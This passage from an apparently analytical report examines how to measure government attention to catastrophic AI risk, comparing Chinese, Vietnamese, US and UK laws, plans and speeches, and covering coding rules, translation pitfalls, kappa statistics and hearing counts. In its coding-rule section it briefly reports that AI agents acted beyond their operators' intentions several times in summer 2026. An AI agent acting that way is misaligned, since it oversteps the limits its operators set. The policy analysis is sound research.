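AI accounts for one of the plan's 60 entries, or about 1.7%, and for none of the 34 in the tiers that lead to a reading. The entry covers legislation on the "healthy development" of AI and appears in the same sentence as taxation, agriculture and online abuse. The departments concerned are asked to proceed with research and drafting, but no date is set for a bill. The Standing Committee can add bills during the year to carry out the Party leadership's decisions, including on national security, so an AI law could still come quickly despite its low place in the plan.

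The State Council published its own plan on the same day, 11 May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). In it, the government promises to "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (translated by Sun, 2026, in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*). A researcher would expect an AI law soon from reading this plan alone, but not from reading only the Standing Committee's. The two plans are compatible because ministries write most bills, so the government could be speeding up a draft that the legislature does not expect to vote on this year.

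Translation adds to the confusion. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised to "accelerate research on legislation" in AI, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). In aisafetychina's version, she promised to "accelerate research and legislation", which is a much stronger commitment.

China's State Council first announced plans for an AI law in 2023, a year before the British government promised its frontier AI bill. Later plans were vaguer, and by the end of 2025 Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, had concluded that the law was still under consideration but not urgent. A count of official mentions would not show that either the law or the British bill had been delayed.

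Chinese legal scholars have drafted AI laws of their own, some of which deal directly with catastrophe. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued that the State Council should have the power to suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival. In spring 2026, Zhou's academy and a group at the China University of Political Science and Law published proposals on extreme risks, including loss of control (AI Safety in China covers both). A third group, at Nanjing University, drafted a shorter law of general principles. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) also describes two state media articles from that April that opposed any unified AI law, one because conditions were "not ripe".

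These drafts and articles are a way to test opinion. The leadership had probably not settled the question, since state media seldom argue against a law the leadership has already approved. The drafts show that Chinese scholars can discuss human extinction in print, but a coder should not count them as attention by the legislature.

### What the legislature did pass

China's legislature has made one clear decision on AI safety. In October 2025 its Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and the amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the article's main paragraph, the state is to support research, build up data and computing power, improve ethical rules, strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, and promote the use of AI. Only the fourth of these five provisions is mainly about risk, and it mentions no specific danger.

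Zou Xuegeng (2026), a law professor writing in Guangming Daily, says the amendment wrote into law principles that were already scattered through ministry rules. If that is right, much of the attention came earlier and from the ministries, and a researcher who dated it by the law would place it too late. The amendment also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for network operators whose failures cause especially serious harm. The fine is for breaching existing network security duties, and the AI article places no new duty on companies.

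China's courts also make rules on AI. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance for judges on AI disputes, including cases over faked faces and voices. This counts as a decision because the court is telling lower courts how to rule, but Zou's examples from the guidance concern personal rights rather than catastrophic risk.

### Framework 2.0

The most detailed official Chinese text on catastrophic risk is a technical document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. TC260, a committee that writes technical standards, released it with the national computer emergency response centre. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration of China. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that contributors came from universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

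The framework covers nearly 30 risks. It warns that terrorists could use AI systems to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and recommends keeping such sensitive material out of training data. An appendix calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. The framework also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

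A keyword search for "loss of control" would group two different risks together. In the English version, the passage on weapons warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", meaning that dangerous knowledge might spread, which is a form of misuse. The appendix is about AI systems that people can't stop.

Sheehan and Singer emphasise that the framework is not binding. It is best read as advice backed by a powerful regulator. They think it is aimed mainly at Chinese officials and companies, despite its English translation, because the regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later.

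Advice of this kind can turn into rules. Four months after the first framework appeared in 2024, TC260 drafted a list of standards to carry it out, and some are now in force. But these cover the labelling of AI-generated content, so the passages on catastrophe may not become rules as quickly.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March, and its chair, Zhou Bowen, called for anticipating frontier risks. In April the committee published six priorities for the year, including AI agents, data protection and services that imitate people. None was specifically about weapons or loss of control. TC260's 90-page report on agents then listed 11 threats, mostly practical ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though it also proposed limits on agents' autonomy. Catastrophic risk seems to get less attention the closer a document is to setting rules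 that companies must follow, although the May guidelines on agents did name operational loss of control.

### A medium-to-low priority

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report on AI safety. It ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in some industries. It gave medium-to-low priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence, which it thought would cause very severe harm but was unlikely in the near term. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

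CAICT was setting an order for governance work, not judging that loss of control matters less than data leaks. A ranking that gives weight to likelihood and maturity could put leaks first even if loss of control had the higher expected harm. Suppose a leak does 1 unit of harm and has a 90% chance of happening, while loss of control does 1,000 units and has a 1% chance. The expected harm is then 0.9 units for the leak and 10 for loss of control. The order is useful for measuring neglectedness because it suggests where effort will go.

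The ranking is advice, and it predates the break-ins of summer 2026. CAICT might now put the likelihood higher. It had already begun to change its testing programme in February 2026, when it added loss of control, deception and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark. However, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list.

CAICT's tests so far give a different picture from its writing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a CAICT assessment that rated two of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as high-risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. This work addresses a risk that could become catastrophic, but it would not show up in a search for the word "catastrophe".

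The CAICT report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had previously stressed their importance. Three days later, the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". The white paper states the government's position, so it has much more authority than a think tank's report. A coder who treated CAICT's report as the Chinese state's position would have recorded no attention to AI-assisted weapons in the same week the government expressed concern about them.

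### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. His essay on AI appeared on 13 September 2026 in a magazine published by the Cyberspace Administration of China. A summary by the financial news service Gelonghui gives the six risks:

| Risk | What Chen described |
|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces spreading rumours with deepfakes and automated accounts |
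| Cyberattack | Models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber making attacks cheaper and easier |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies collecting data; Chinese users giving secrets to foreign AI products |
| Unequal development | Other countries restricting access to advanced technology |
| Social governance | Bias, misuse of personal data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions |
| Warfare | AI in intelligence, targeting and command |

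The list of six does not include loss of control, although Xi had called for AI to stay under human control two months earlier. The cyberattack entry is probably the closest to catastrophic risk, since Chen said such attacks endanger critical infrastructure. The list fits the ministry's job of catching spies and protecting the Party, so it is better evidence of the ministry's priorities than of the whole government's.

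China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen called for a platform to monitor AI risks, closer coordination between departments and faster work on specific AI laws. The essay does not record a decision, and a minister can't order most of these measures alone. Chen may have been preparing readers for a policy that the leadership had already agreed, or arguing for a larger role for his own ministry. An official platform within a few months would suggest that he had been announcing policy, while a long silence would suggest lobbying.

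Much of the essay repeats ideas that are not Chen's own. Cowhig's (2026) translation, in *2026*, shows that it opens by quoting Xi and then discusses eight aspects of his statements on AI. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"), notes that Chen also reused language from the Shanghai speech. As with other repeated Party language, a coder should count only what is new, here the six risks and the proposals.

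Chen's essay and Narayan's statement to the British Parliament six days earlier are both ministers' texts on AI risk, but only Narayan's listed spending. Narayan also had to answer to Parliament for what he said, while Chen's readers had no formal way to question him.

### Vietnam's AI law

Most research on AI policy in one-party states is about China, because China has the leading AI companies. Vietnam is also a one-party state. Its National Assembly passed a law on the digital technology industry with provisions on AI in June 2025, and a general AI law on 10 December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. Counting national laws would make Vietnam look more concerned about AI than China.

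The AI law sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, mainly by the harm they could do to people, organisations and the state. It places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, bans certain uses and requires companies to deal with serious incidents. It also states the principle that people must keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene. Because this principle covers loan-scoring programs as well as advanced agents, a strict coder should not count it as attention to catastrophic loss of control. The law most closely resembles the EU's rules on high-risk systems.

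More is publicly known about how Vietnam's AI law came about. The Party's Politburo set the direction in December 2024 with a resolution on science and technology. The government then brought a bill to the Assembly's autumn 2025 session, where deputies debated it and voted within about two months. Vietnamese media reported which deputies wanted which changes and the result of the vote. Deputies also question ministers in televised sessions. China's legislature releases drafts of many laws for comment, but the public usually learns what its members say about a bill only from official summaries. It has not yet published a draft AI law.

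Edmund Malesky and Paul Schuler analyzed the question sessions in "Nodding or Needling" (2010). Deputies who worked full-time, were nominated locally or had faced more competitive elections were more likely to speak up and to press ministers on local concerns. Party officials control who may stand for election, so they also influence how much criticism the record contains. Even so, the record shows which issues individual deputies cared about, which China's published record rarely does.

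More publicity does not always make such a record more honest. For "The Adverse Effects of Sunshine", Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) ran an experiment in which a Vietnamese news site published profiles of randomly chosen deputies and their performance in question sessions. The profiles had little effect on average, but in provinces with high internet use, the profiled deputies took less part in later sessions and were less likely to return to the Assembly. Chinese deputies in a closed meeting might speak more freely than Vietnamese deputies on television, but outsiders would not hear what they said.

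One-party states therefore differ too much in openness for a single correction to fit all their counts. Suppose China's legislature publishes a fifth of its discussion of AI and Vietnam's publishes four-fifths. To allow for what is hidden, a researcher would multiply China's count by 5 and Vietnam's by 1.25. Using China's multiplier for both would overstate Vietnam's attention fourfold. Stanford HAI's search of parliamentary debates instead understates Vietnam's attention, because it includes China's legislature but leaves out Vietnam's, the more open of the two.

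## Coding catastrophic risk across languages

After collecting the documents, a researcher has to decide which passages are about catastrophic AI risk. Keywords are a poor guide because the most important Chinese terms and their English counterparts have more than one meaning. If coders count ambiguous passages more readily in one language than in the other, the coding itself will produce an apparent difference in attention.

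### Four Chinese terms

| Term | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 安全 (*anquan*) | Safety from accidents | Security against attack or subversion |
| 可控 (*kekong*) | People can control the technology | The technology doesn't depend on foreign suppliers |
| 失控 (*shikong*) | A machine stops behaving as intended | People can no longer manage or stop it |
| 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | General-purpose AI, such as today's large language models |

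Translators render *anquan* as either "safety" or "security", and their choice affects what an English search finds. TC260, the committee behind China's AI safety framework, gave its 2024 requirements for generative AI an English title containing "security". CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, uses "safety" because the text is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" in a passage about long-standing fears of AI that mentions Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. A search for "safety" would find CSET's translation, which covers copyright and questions about China's political system, but could miss the white paper.

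Chinese writers use the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In the preface to *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (CAICT, 2026) ("Blue book on AI safety governance"), one sentence compares the *anquan* of AI with that of networks and data. An English writer would probably call these "AI safety", "cybersecurity" and "data security".

Specialists disagree about how much the Chinese term *anquan* now has in common with Western ideas of AI safety. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that its ambiguous definition has begun to include international concerns, including existential risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more cautious, describing a December 2024 pledge on AI *anquan* by companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei as an example of "imagined convergence". Both could be right, since a term can include catastrophe without usually referring to it. Either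 way, the word alone isn't enough to code a passage as being about catastrophic risk.

Xi Jinping used *kekong* in two ways in his speech to the Politburo in April 2025. One passage, in Xinhua's Chinese readout, calls on China to 构建自主可控、协同运行的人工智能基础软硬件系统. It has at least two defensible translations:

| Translation | How a coder might classify it |
|---|---|
| Build an autonomously controllable and coordinated system of basic AI software and hardware | Keeping autonomous AI under control |
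| Build basic AI software and hardware that work together and do not depend on foreign suppliers | Industrial policy |

The first translation is close to the Chinese, and CSET also uses "autonomously controllable". The second better conveys what Xi meant, because the rest of the sentence is about mastering advanced chips and basic software. Later in the speech he also called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, but in a paragraph on risk. A coder therefore has to determine who is supposed to control what. When 自主 ("independent" or "autonomous") comes directly before *kekong*, the phrase usually refers to suppliers.

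*Shikong* is closer to the English "loss of control", but it isn't a technical term. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, found no established definition of the word as applied to AI in Chinese literature. It distinguishes two meanings, one in which a thing no longer follows rules or human wishes and another in which people lose the ability to manage it. A delivery robot that wanders off its route could fit the first meaning without endangering many people.

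Searching for *shikong* can also miss relevant texts. Weng Chunlu's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance", 2025) uses the metaphor of a "Chernobyl accident" in AI and proposes planning for worst cases, but its abstract doesn't contain the word *shikong*. Weng is a doctoral student at the Central Party School, so the article is weak evidence of the leadership's views, but a senior official could also use a metaphor instead of *shikong*.

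Even Chinese specialists use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* in different senses. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the nuclear analogy trap"), give large language models as its leading example, so "general-purpose AI" is the natural translation. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and China's approach"), a draft report by a Tsinghua University institute and Alibaba, equates it with "strong AI", which is much closer to AGI. The Politburo used the term in April 2023 without defining it, and the new Five-Year Plan has the same ambiguity.

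In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) started their Chinese search with this term and used the results to find others, including 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment"). This is a good way to build a list of search terms. But they were looking for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection is evidence that such statements exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

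### English is ambiguous too

An American politician who promises "AI safety" may mean protecting children from chatbots, and "AI security" can refer to defending computer networks or stopping terrorists from building a biological weapon. Andy Ogles covered both network defense and bioterrorism in his opening statement at the June 2026 House hearing on AI security.

Governments also change their vocabulary. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) noted that the second Trump administration was avoiding the word "safety". A search for "AI safety" might therefore show attention falling in both countries when the drop was partly a change in wording.

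### A coding rule with three tests

A better rule looks at what a passage describes instead of which words it uses:

1. **Scale.** Does the passage describe harm to very large numbers of people, or name something that could cause it, such as a biological weapon?
2. **Cause.** Would the harm come from people misusing advanced AI, or from an AI system that people cannot control?
3. **Action.** Does the document call for government action on the danger, or announce some?

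A passage has to meet the first two tests to count as catastrophic AI risk. The third test separates passages that only express concern from those that also call for action. Coders can use the whole document to answer it, because officials often describe a danger in one paragraph and propose a response in another. If an answer is unclear, the passage counts only on a broad reading.

Coders should be able to point to the words behind each answer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) coded a type of risk only if a specific passage supported it, and worked from full texts, never summaries. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies describe AI risks, excluded generic remarks about risk and the views of outside parties. Excluding outside views matters for political texts too, because a minister may quote a critic's warning in order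 to reject it.

Four short passages show how the rule works:

- **United States.** In a 2024 framework collected by Wasil and Durgin, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King warned that advanced AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.
- **United Kingdom.** Narayan told Parliament in September 2026 that AI capabilities could become a "significant risk to public safety and national security" if they outran the means of controlling them.
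- **European Union.** The AI Act's recital on systemic risk refers to weapons development and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".
- **China.** At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi said that "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The quotation, including the omission, comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence.

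| Passage | Scale | Cause | Action | Counts as catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Yes | Misuse | Yes, elsewhere in the framework | Yes |
| UK | Unclear | Loss of control | Yes, with funding | Only on the broad reading |
| EU | Yes | Both | Yes, in the Act's articles | Yes |
| China | Unclear | Loss of control | Yes | Only on the broad reading |

Xi's passage is coded the same way as Narayan's because neither gives a scale for the harm. The scale has to come from the text because loss of control isn't always catastrophic, though some coders would argue that it is by definition. In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted beyond their operators' intentions several times without causing mass harm. These four passages illustrate the rule and can't be used to rank the countries.

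Xi's sentence is more direct than his call for AI to stay under human control, but it is easy to overinterpret. In the July version of its memo, MIRI introduced the quotation by saying that Xi had warned AI "could escape human control". MIRI left that explanation out of the October update. A coder should work from Xi's full sentence in Chinese, without anyone else's introduction.

The words quoted above from the EU recital also appear in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a statement on AI safety with 29 signatories, including the United States, China and Britain. Diplomats reuse wording much as Party officials do, so the recital is evidence that the EU adopted the concern, but not an independent description of it.

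### When the threat is to the Party's rule

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, included political security among his six AI risks, and many technical documents treat it as part of *anquan*. The draft standard in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, for example, uses safety and security to cover both physical safety and censorship of criticism of Party rule. CSET describes another draft standard, on generative AI services, as mainly about preventing content the Party finds objectionable.

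One argument for counting threats to the regime as catastrophic risk is that China's leaders might regard the fall of the Party as the worst outcome AI could produce, so a definition that leaves it out reflects an outsider's values. Another is that the collapse of a government can lead to mass violence.

Better censorship does little to prevent an engineered pandemic or stop a runaway AI system, so counting it as attention to catastrophic risk would make that risk look less neglected in China than it is.

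The same standard should apply to democracies. The European Parliament included harm to democracy among the dangers of foundation models in 2023, and American politicians worry about deepfakes in elections. A coder who excludes threats to Party rule but includes threats to democracy would favour one political system. The best solution is probably to use a separate category for threats to the political order in every country. A passage in that category would count as catastrophic risk only if it also met the tests of scale and cause.

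Some passages combine catastrophic risk with national security and social stability. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the internet regulator's website that Framework 2.0 aims to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. The reference to human survival meets the test of scale, and the loss of control that concerns the framework is the cause. A coder can count the passage, but only part of it is about catastrophe, and Wang is a researcher, not a senior official.

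Leaders may also welcome AI as a means of political control. In CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, a note on the November 2025 session about online content concludes that Xi seemed to see AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. Coding that session as fear of AI would record the opposite of his apparent attitude.

### Studies that coded American and Chinese texts together

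Siddiqui and colleagues read 44 documents in their original languages, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. They collected the documents in April 2024 and finished the analysis that June, before Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which features heavily in the American side of the analysis. Government documents came from the Digital Policy Alert database and a report by Concordia AI. They added company papers but left out international declarations and think-tank reports, because they wanted to know what each country told its own people.

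They went through each document line by line and sorted 430 quotations into categories adapted from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. They then graded how far the two countries' views of each risk overlapped:

| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
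| Weak | Privacy |

"Dangerous capabilities", a category the study added, is the closest to catastrophic risk. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as hacking, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication, so its single grade hides differences between them. Chinese and American documents overlapped quite strongly on weapons, although the American ones mentioned them more often. The study found some concern in the Chinese documents about AI systems that evade human control, but far more in the American ones.

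The two countries could also place the same danger under different headings. CAICT's safety tests listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, whereas Biden's order addressed whether AI made weapons easier to build. A coder who looked only at CAICT's headings would miss the connection. Coders also need to record which version of a document they read, because a 2024 TC260 standard mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons but a later draft did not.

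Overlap measures agreement, and two governments can agree about a risk that neither spends much time on. Total quotations are also a poor guide to political attention, because the ranking depends on which documents are counted. China has 241 quotations and the United States has 189, but nearly half of the Chinese ones come from companies. If only Party, state and legislative documents are counted, China has 82 and the United States has 163.

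The study has no formal statistic for agreement between coders. Two authors judged each case of overlap and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. This method can produce careful judgements, but it doesn't show whether another pair of researchers would have made the same ones.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) mapped risks in 16 company policies and eight government policies: two from the EU, one from the United States and five from China. It identified 314 detailed types of risk and grouped them into 45 broader categories. The EU and Chinese policies each covered 23 of the 45. For the United States, the paper gives 20 in one place and 16 in another. It also refers to seven categories shared by all three but lists ten.

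The shared category "Autonomous Unsafe Operation of Systems" covers much more than catastrophic risk, although it sounds like loss of control. Its Chinese examples include using generative AI in medical information services and automated control systems. "Disrupting Social Order" appears only in Chinese policies. The EU total also depends on what counts as a signal, because only seven of its 23 categories come with mandatory requirements in the AI Act, and many of the others appear only in recitals.

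Both studies are useful sources of passages and categories, but they describe the policies of early 2024. Neither has a category limited to catastrophic AI risk.

### When the official English differs from the Chinese

The Chinese government publishes English versions of many important statements, which are convenient for foreign researchers. In *What's Lost in Translation?*, Mokry compared selected passages from 91 foreign policy speeches and documents issued between 2013 and 2019 with their official English translations. She divided the differences into minor ones that left the meaning intact, differences in degree (such as a weaker verb), and substantive ones.

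More than half of the documents contained at least one difference, and almost half had one of degree or substance. Of the substantive differences, 91% changed the intentions that China signalled. The Chinese text was usually more assertive, with ambitions that fitted less well with existing international rules. It also tended to be more detailed, including about threats. For example, the Chinese version of Xi's 2016 speech to the G20 described problems in the international environment in detail, but the English version omitted this description.

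A researcher who coded only the English might therefore miss warnings about AI. This is an extrapolation, because Mokry studied foreign policy, and the pattern could reverse for AI if Chinese officials want to look responsible abroad. The type of document also matters, since every report to a Party congress differed between the two languages, but most of the domestic speeches by the Party leader and foreign ministers did not.

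Bell (2022), in *'Translators and traitors'*, writes that the Chinese foreign ministry's translations are often edited paraphrases. News agencies' versions also vary. Xinhua's English report on the April 2025 study session, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI*, appeared on a China Daily site on 27 April. Two days later, the same site carried a differently worded Xinhua report on the session. Software that removes identical texts would keep both, so a researcher might count one speech twice.

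Machine translation is an easy way to find such problems. When Mokry put the Chinese texts through Google Translate and DeepL, the translations showed all the differences in degree and about 95% and 97%, respectively, of the substantive ones. A specialist still has to check the important passages, because machine translation can't reliably settle what an ambiguous term means.

### How to check the coding

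Coders should work in the original language wherever possible. When they have to use translations, these are commonly checked by back-translation, in which a second translator puts the English back into Chinese without seeing the original. This can catch omissions and changes in emphasis, but it works less well for set phrases. A translator would turn "autonomously controllable" straight back into 自主可控, so the translation would pass the check even though it could mislead an English reader. Having one person code the Chinese and another code the English would be more likely to expose the problem.

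Two people should also code the same passages independently. Suppose they go through 100 passages:

| | B: catastrophic | B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophic | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| A: other | 6 | 82 | 88 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds impressive. But most passages aren't about catastrophe, so two people would agree on many of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

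κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is (0.12 × 0.14) + (0.88 × 0.86), or about 0.77. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.77) ÷ (1 − 0.77), or about 0.56 if chance agreement is not rounded first. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement is only moderate because, of the 18 passages that at least one coder marked as catastrophic, both coders marked just eight.

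Coders can agree least on the category that matters most. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people sorted 87 requirements from the EU AI Act into three groups. Their overall agreement was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, but they agreed least about which requirements concerned risks specific to AI.

A high kappa within each language shows that coders agree with each other, but the Chinese-language and English-language groups could still set different thresholds for catastrophe. One way to test for this is to have both groups code a document that exists in both languages, such as Framework 2.0. If the Chinese-language group finds 12 catastrophic passages and the English-language group finds six, the gap must come from the translation or the coders, because the policy is the same.

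### Language models as coders

Language models can read thousands of documents in many languages, but they have trouble with fine distinctions. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) tested eight models on sentences from election manifestos in 32 languages. Human coders had already assigned each sentence to one of 56 codes in seven broad domains. On a common set of 30,000 sentences, the best model matched the human coders' domain 65% of the time and their exact code 48% of the time. For the weakest model, the figures were 38% and 21%.

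The coding scheme is difficult for people too. In an older test of trained human coders, average agreement with the official answers was 47% on a British text and 60% on one from New Zealand. The texts differ, so these figures can't be compared directly with the scores above. Models can do well on a simpler question. *Unmitigated?* used a model to decide whether passages in company documents acknowledged any AI risk. The model agreed with human coders more (kappa of 0.64 to 0.88) than they agreed with each other (0.43 to 0.72).

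Coding catastrophic risk is probably between the two tasks in difficulty. It needs only a yes or no, but the distinction between a general warning about AI and a warning of catastrophe is subtle. Li and Fang found that models often identified a sentence's subject but then assigned a neighbouring code. Similarly, a model could correctly identify a passage as about AI *anquan* but count a warning about data leaks as one about catastrophe.

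Models did about as well on non-English manifesto sentences as on English ones. But the Chinese Communist Party doesn't publish election manifestos, so the result may not apply to its documents. Most of the models ran with little or no time for reasoning, and newer ones may do better.

Individual answers were less stable than the averages. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, changed 24–36% of the codes but lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This matters for a rare subject because a country may have only a handful of relevant passages, so a few changed codes could double or halve its score. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) also warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that models' assessments of AI policies vary with the prompt and the model.

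For now, models are best used to search widely for possible passages, with people who read the language making the final decision. The model should include doubtful cases, because human coders can reject false alarms but won't normally see the passages it leaves out. Coders should also read a random sample of the rejected passages in each language to check whether the model misses more in Chinese than in English.

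## Putting the signals on a common scale

Once coders have marked the passages about catastrophic AI risk, a researcher has a list of hearings, statements, readouts and plans for each country. Adding up the entries would favour whichever government publishes the most. Researchers can instead measure the share of each venue's agenda devoted to the risk, compare each country with its own past, rate countries on a scale that defines each level, or fit a statistical model that treats attention as a hidden variable and estimates it from the signals. These methods can rank countries differently, as they do for the United States and China in 2025.

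### Share of agenda capacity

share = relevant items ÷ all items the venue took up

This formula assumes that items in a venue take up roughly equal attention, and that one percentage point means the same in every venue.

The official list on People's Daily Online shows five Politburo sessions in 2025, with no gaps in the numbering, so the April session on AI was 20% of the total.

Congress is harder, because there appears to be no official total of hearings on AI. For the denominator, LegiStorm's *Congress and State Legislatures 2025 in Review* (2026) gives 904 House hearings and 897 Senate hearings, or 1,801 in all. For the numerator, the online tracker *Hearings* lists 12 hearings from 2025 with AI in the title, but it covers only some committees. Other records fill some of the gaps:

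- POPVOX's *Committee on Energy and Commerce*, a list of one House committee's meetings, adds three.
- A law firm's round-up, K&L Gates' *Committees on Capitol Hill Continue Debate on Future of Emerging Technologies* (2025), adds two.
- The official record of a June hearing, House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds one.
- The House select committee on China also held its hearing on AI that June.

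That makes at least 19 AI hearings, or about 1.1% of all hearings. The true figure is probably a little higher, since K&L Gates also covered a hearing called "Examining Trends in Innovation and Competition", which a search of titles would miss. Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses at AI hearings that year. At three to five witnesses each, that would mean 20 to 34 hearings, or 1.1% to 1.9%. Searching by committee name would include hearings that aren't about AI, such as one on the stone slab industry held in January 2026 by a House subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name.

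The denominator also has problems. LegiStorm attributes 74 of the Senate hearings to the Intelligence Committee, but some of these may not be hearings in the usual sense. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) describes one of the committee's July meetings as a closed briefing. Removing all 74 leaves the AI share at 1.1%. Whether a count includes subcommittees matters much more. The Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* leaves them out, but 10 of the 12 hearings on the AI tracker took place in subcommittees.

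The share can also change when interest doesn't. Senate hearings rose from 614 in 2024 to 897 in 2025, perhaps partly because a new president's nominees needed confirmation. If Congress had held 19 AI hearings in both years, the share would have fallen from 1.2% to 1.1%.

The choice of venue makes the biggest difference to the comparison. POPVOX lists 47 hearings held by the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2025, of which seven (15%) had AI in the title. The Politburo's share is 20%, so it looks only 1.3 times as attentive as this committee, but 19 times as attentive as Congress. Neither Congress nor the committee is a proper counterpart to the Politburo. The meetings that the president chairs would be a closer match, but no complete public list of them exists.

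Comparing two issues within one venue avoids this difficulty. *On the Hill in 2025*, by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute (EESI), identified 180 congressional hearings on climate, energy and the environment, or 10% of the total. AI had about a tenth as many, although EESI sorted hearings by subject and included wildfires and farming, which captures more hearings than searching titles.

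The same comparison works badly for the Politburo, which has so few sessions that a subject's absence is weak evidence that it is unimportant. The other four sessions in 2025 covered public safety, Party discipline, religion and online content. None was about the economy, though China's leaders did not ignore the economy that year.

### How much five sessions can show

One of the five published sessions in 2025 was about AI, so the 20% share is exact for those sessions. But neglectedness depends on how high a priority AI is for the leadership, and five sessions are weak evidence of that because one different choice of topic would have made the share 0% or 40%.

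An exact binomial interval gives a sense of this uncertainty. It treats the sessions as random draws from a steady underlying share, p, and finds the values of p that are reasonably compatible with the count. For one AI session out of five, the 95% limits come from:

lower limit: 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.5%

upper limit: (1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 72%

The chance of seeing at least one AI session is 2.5% at the interval's lower limit, and the chance of seeing at most one is 2.5% at its upper limit. Leaders don't choose topics at random, so the interval is a rough guide and probably makes the evidence look more precise than it is.

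For Congress, 19 out of 1,801 hearings gives an interval of about 0.6% to 1.6%. The interval is much narrower because there are so many hearings, but it accounts only for chance, not for hearings the count missed.

V-Dem, an academic project that measures democracy, treats a difference between two estimates as more than measurement error when their intervals don't overlap. These two intervals overlap, but that doesn't prove the shares are equal. If the Politburo's underlying share were 1.1%, the same as Congress's, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one of five sessions would be about AI. That low probability is some evidence that the Politburo's share is higher.

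That evidence is much weaker over a longer period. The Politburo held no published session on AI in 2023 or 2024, so its share for 2023–25 was one in 21, or 4.8%, with an interval of 0.1% to 24%. A body with Congress's 2025 share would hold at least one AI session out of 21 about 20% of the time. A researcher who chose 2025 because of the AI session would have found a difference partly because of that choice.

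### Counting only catastrophic risk

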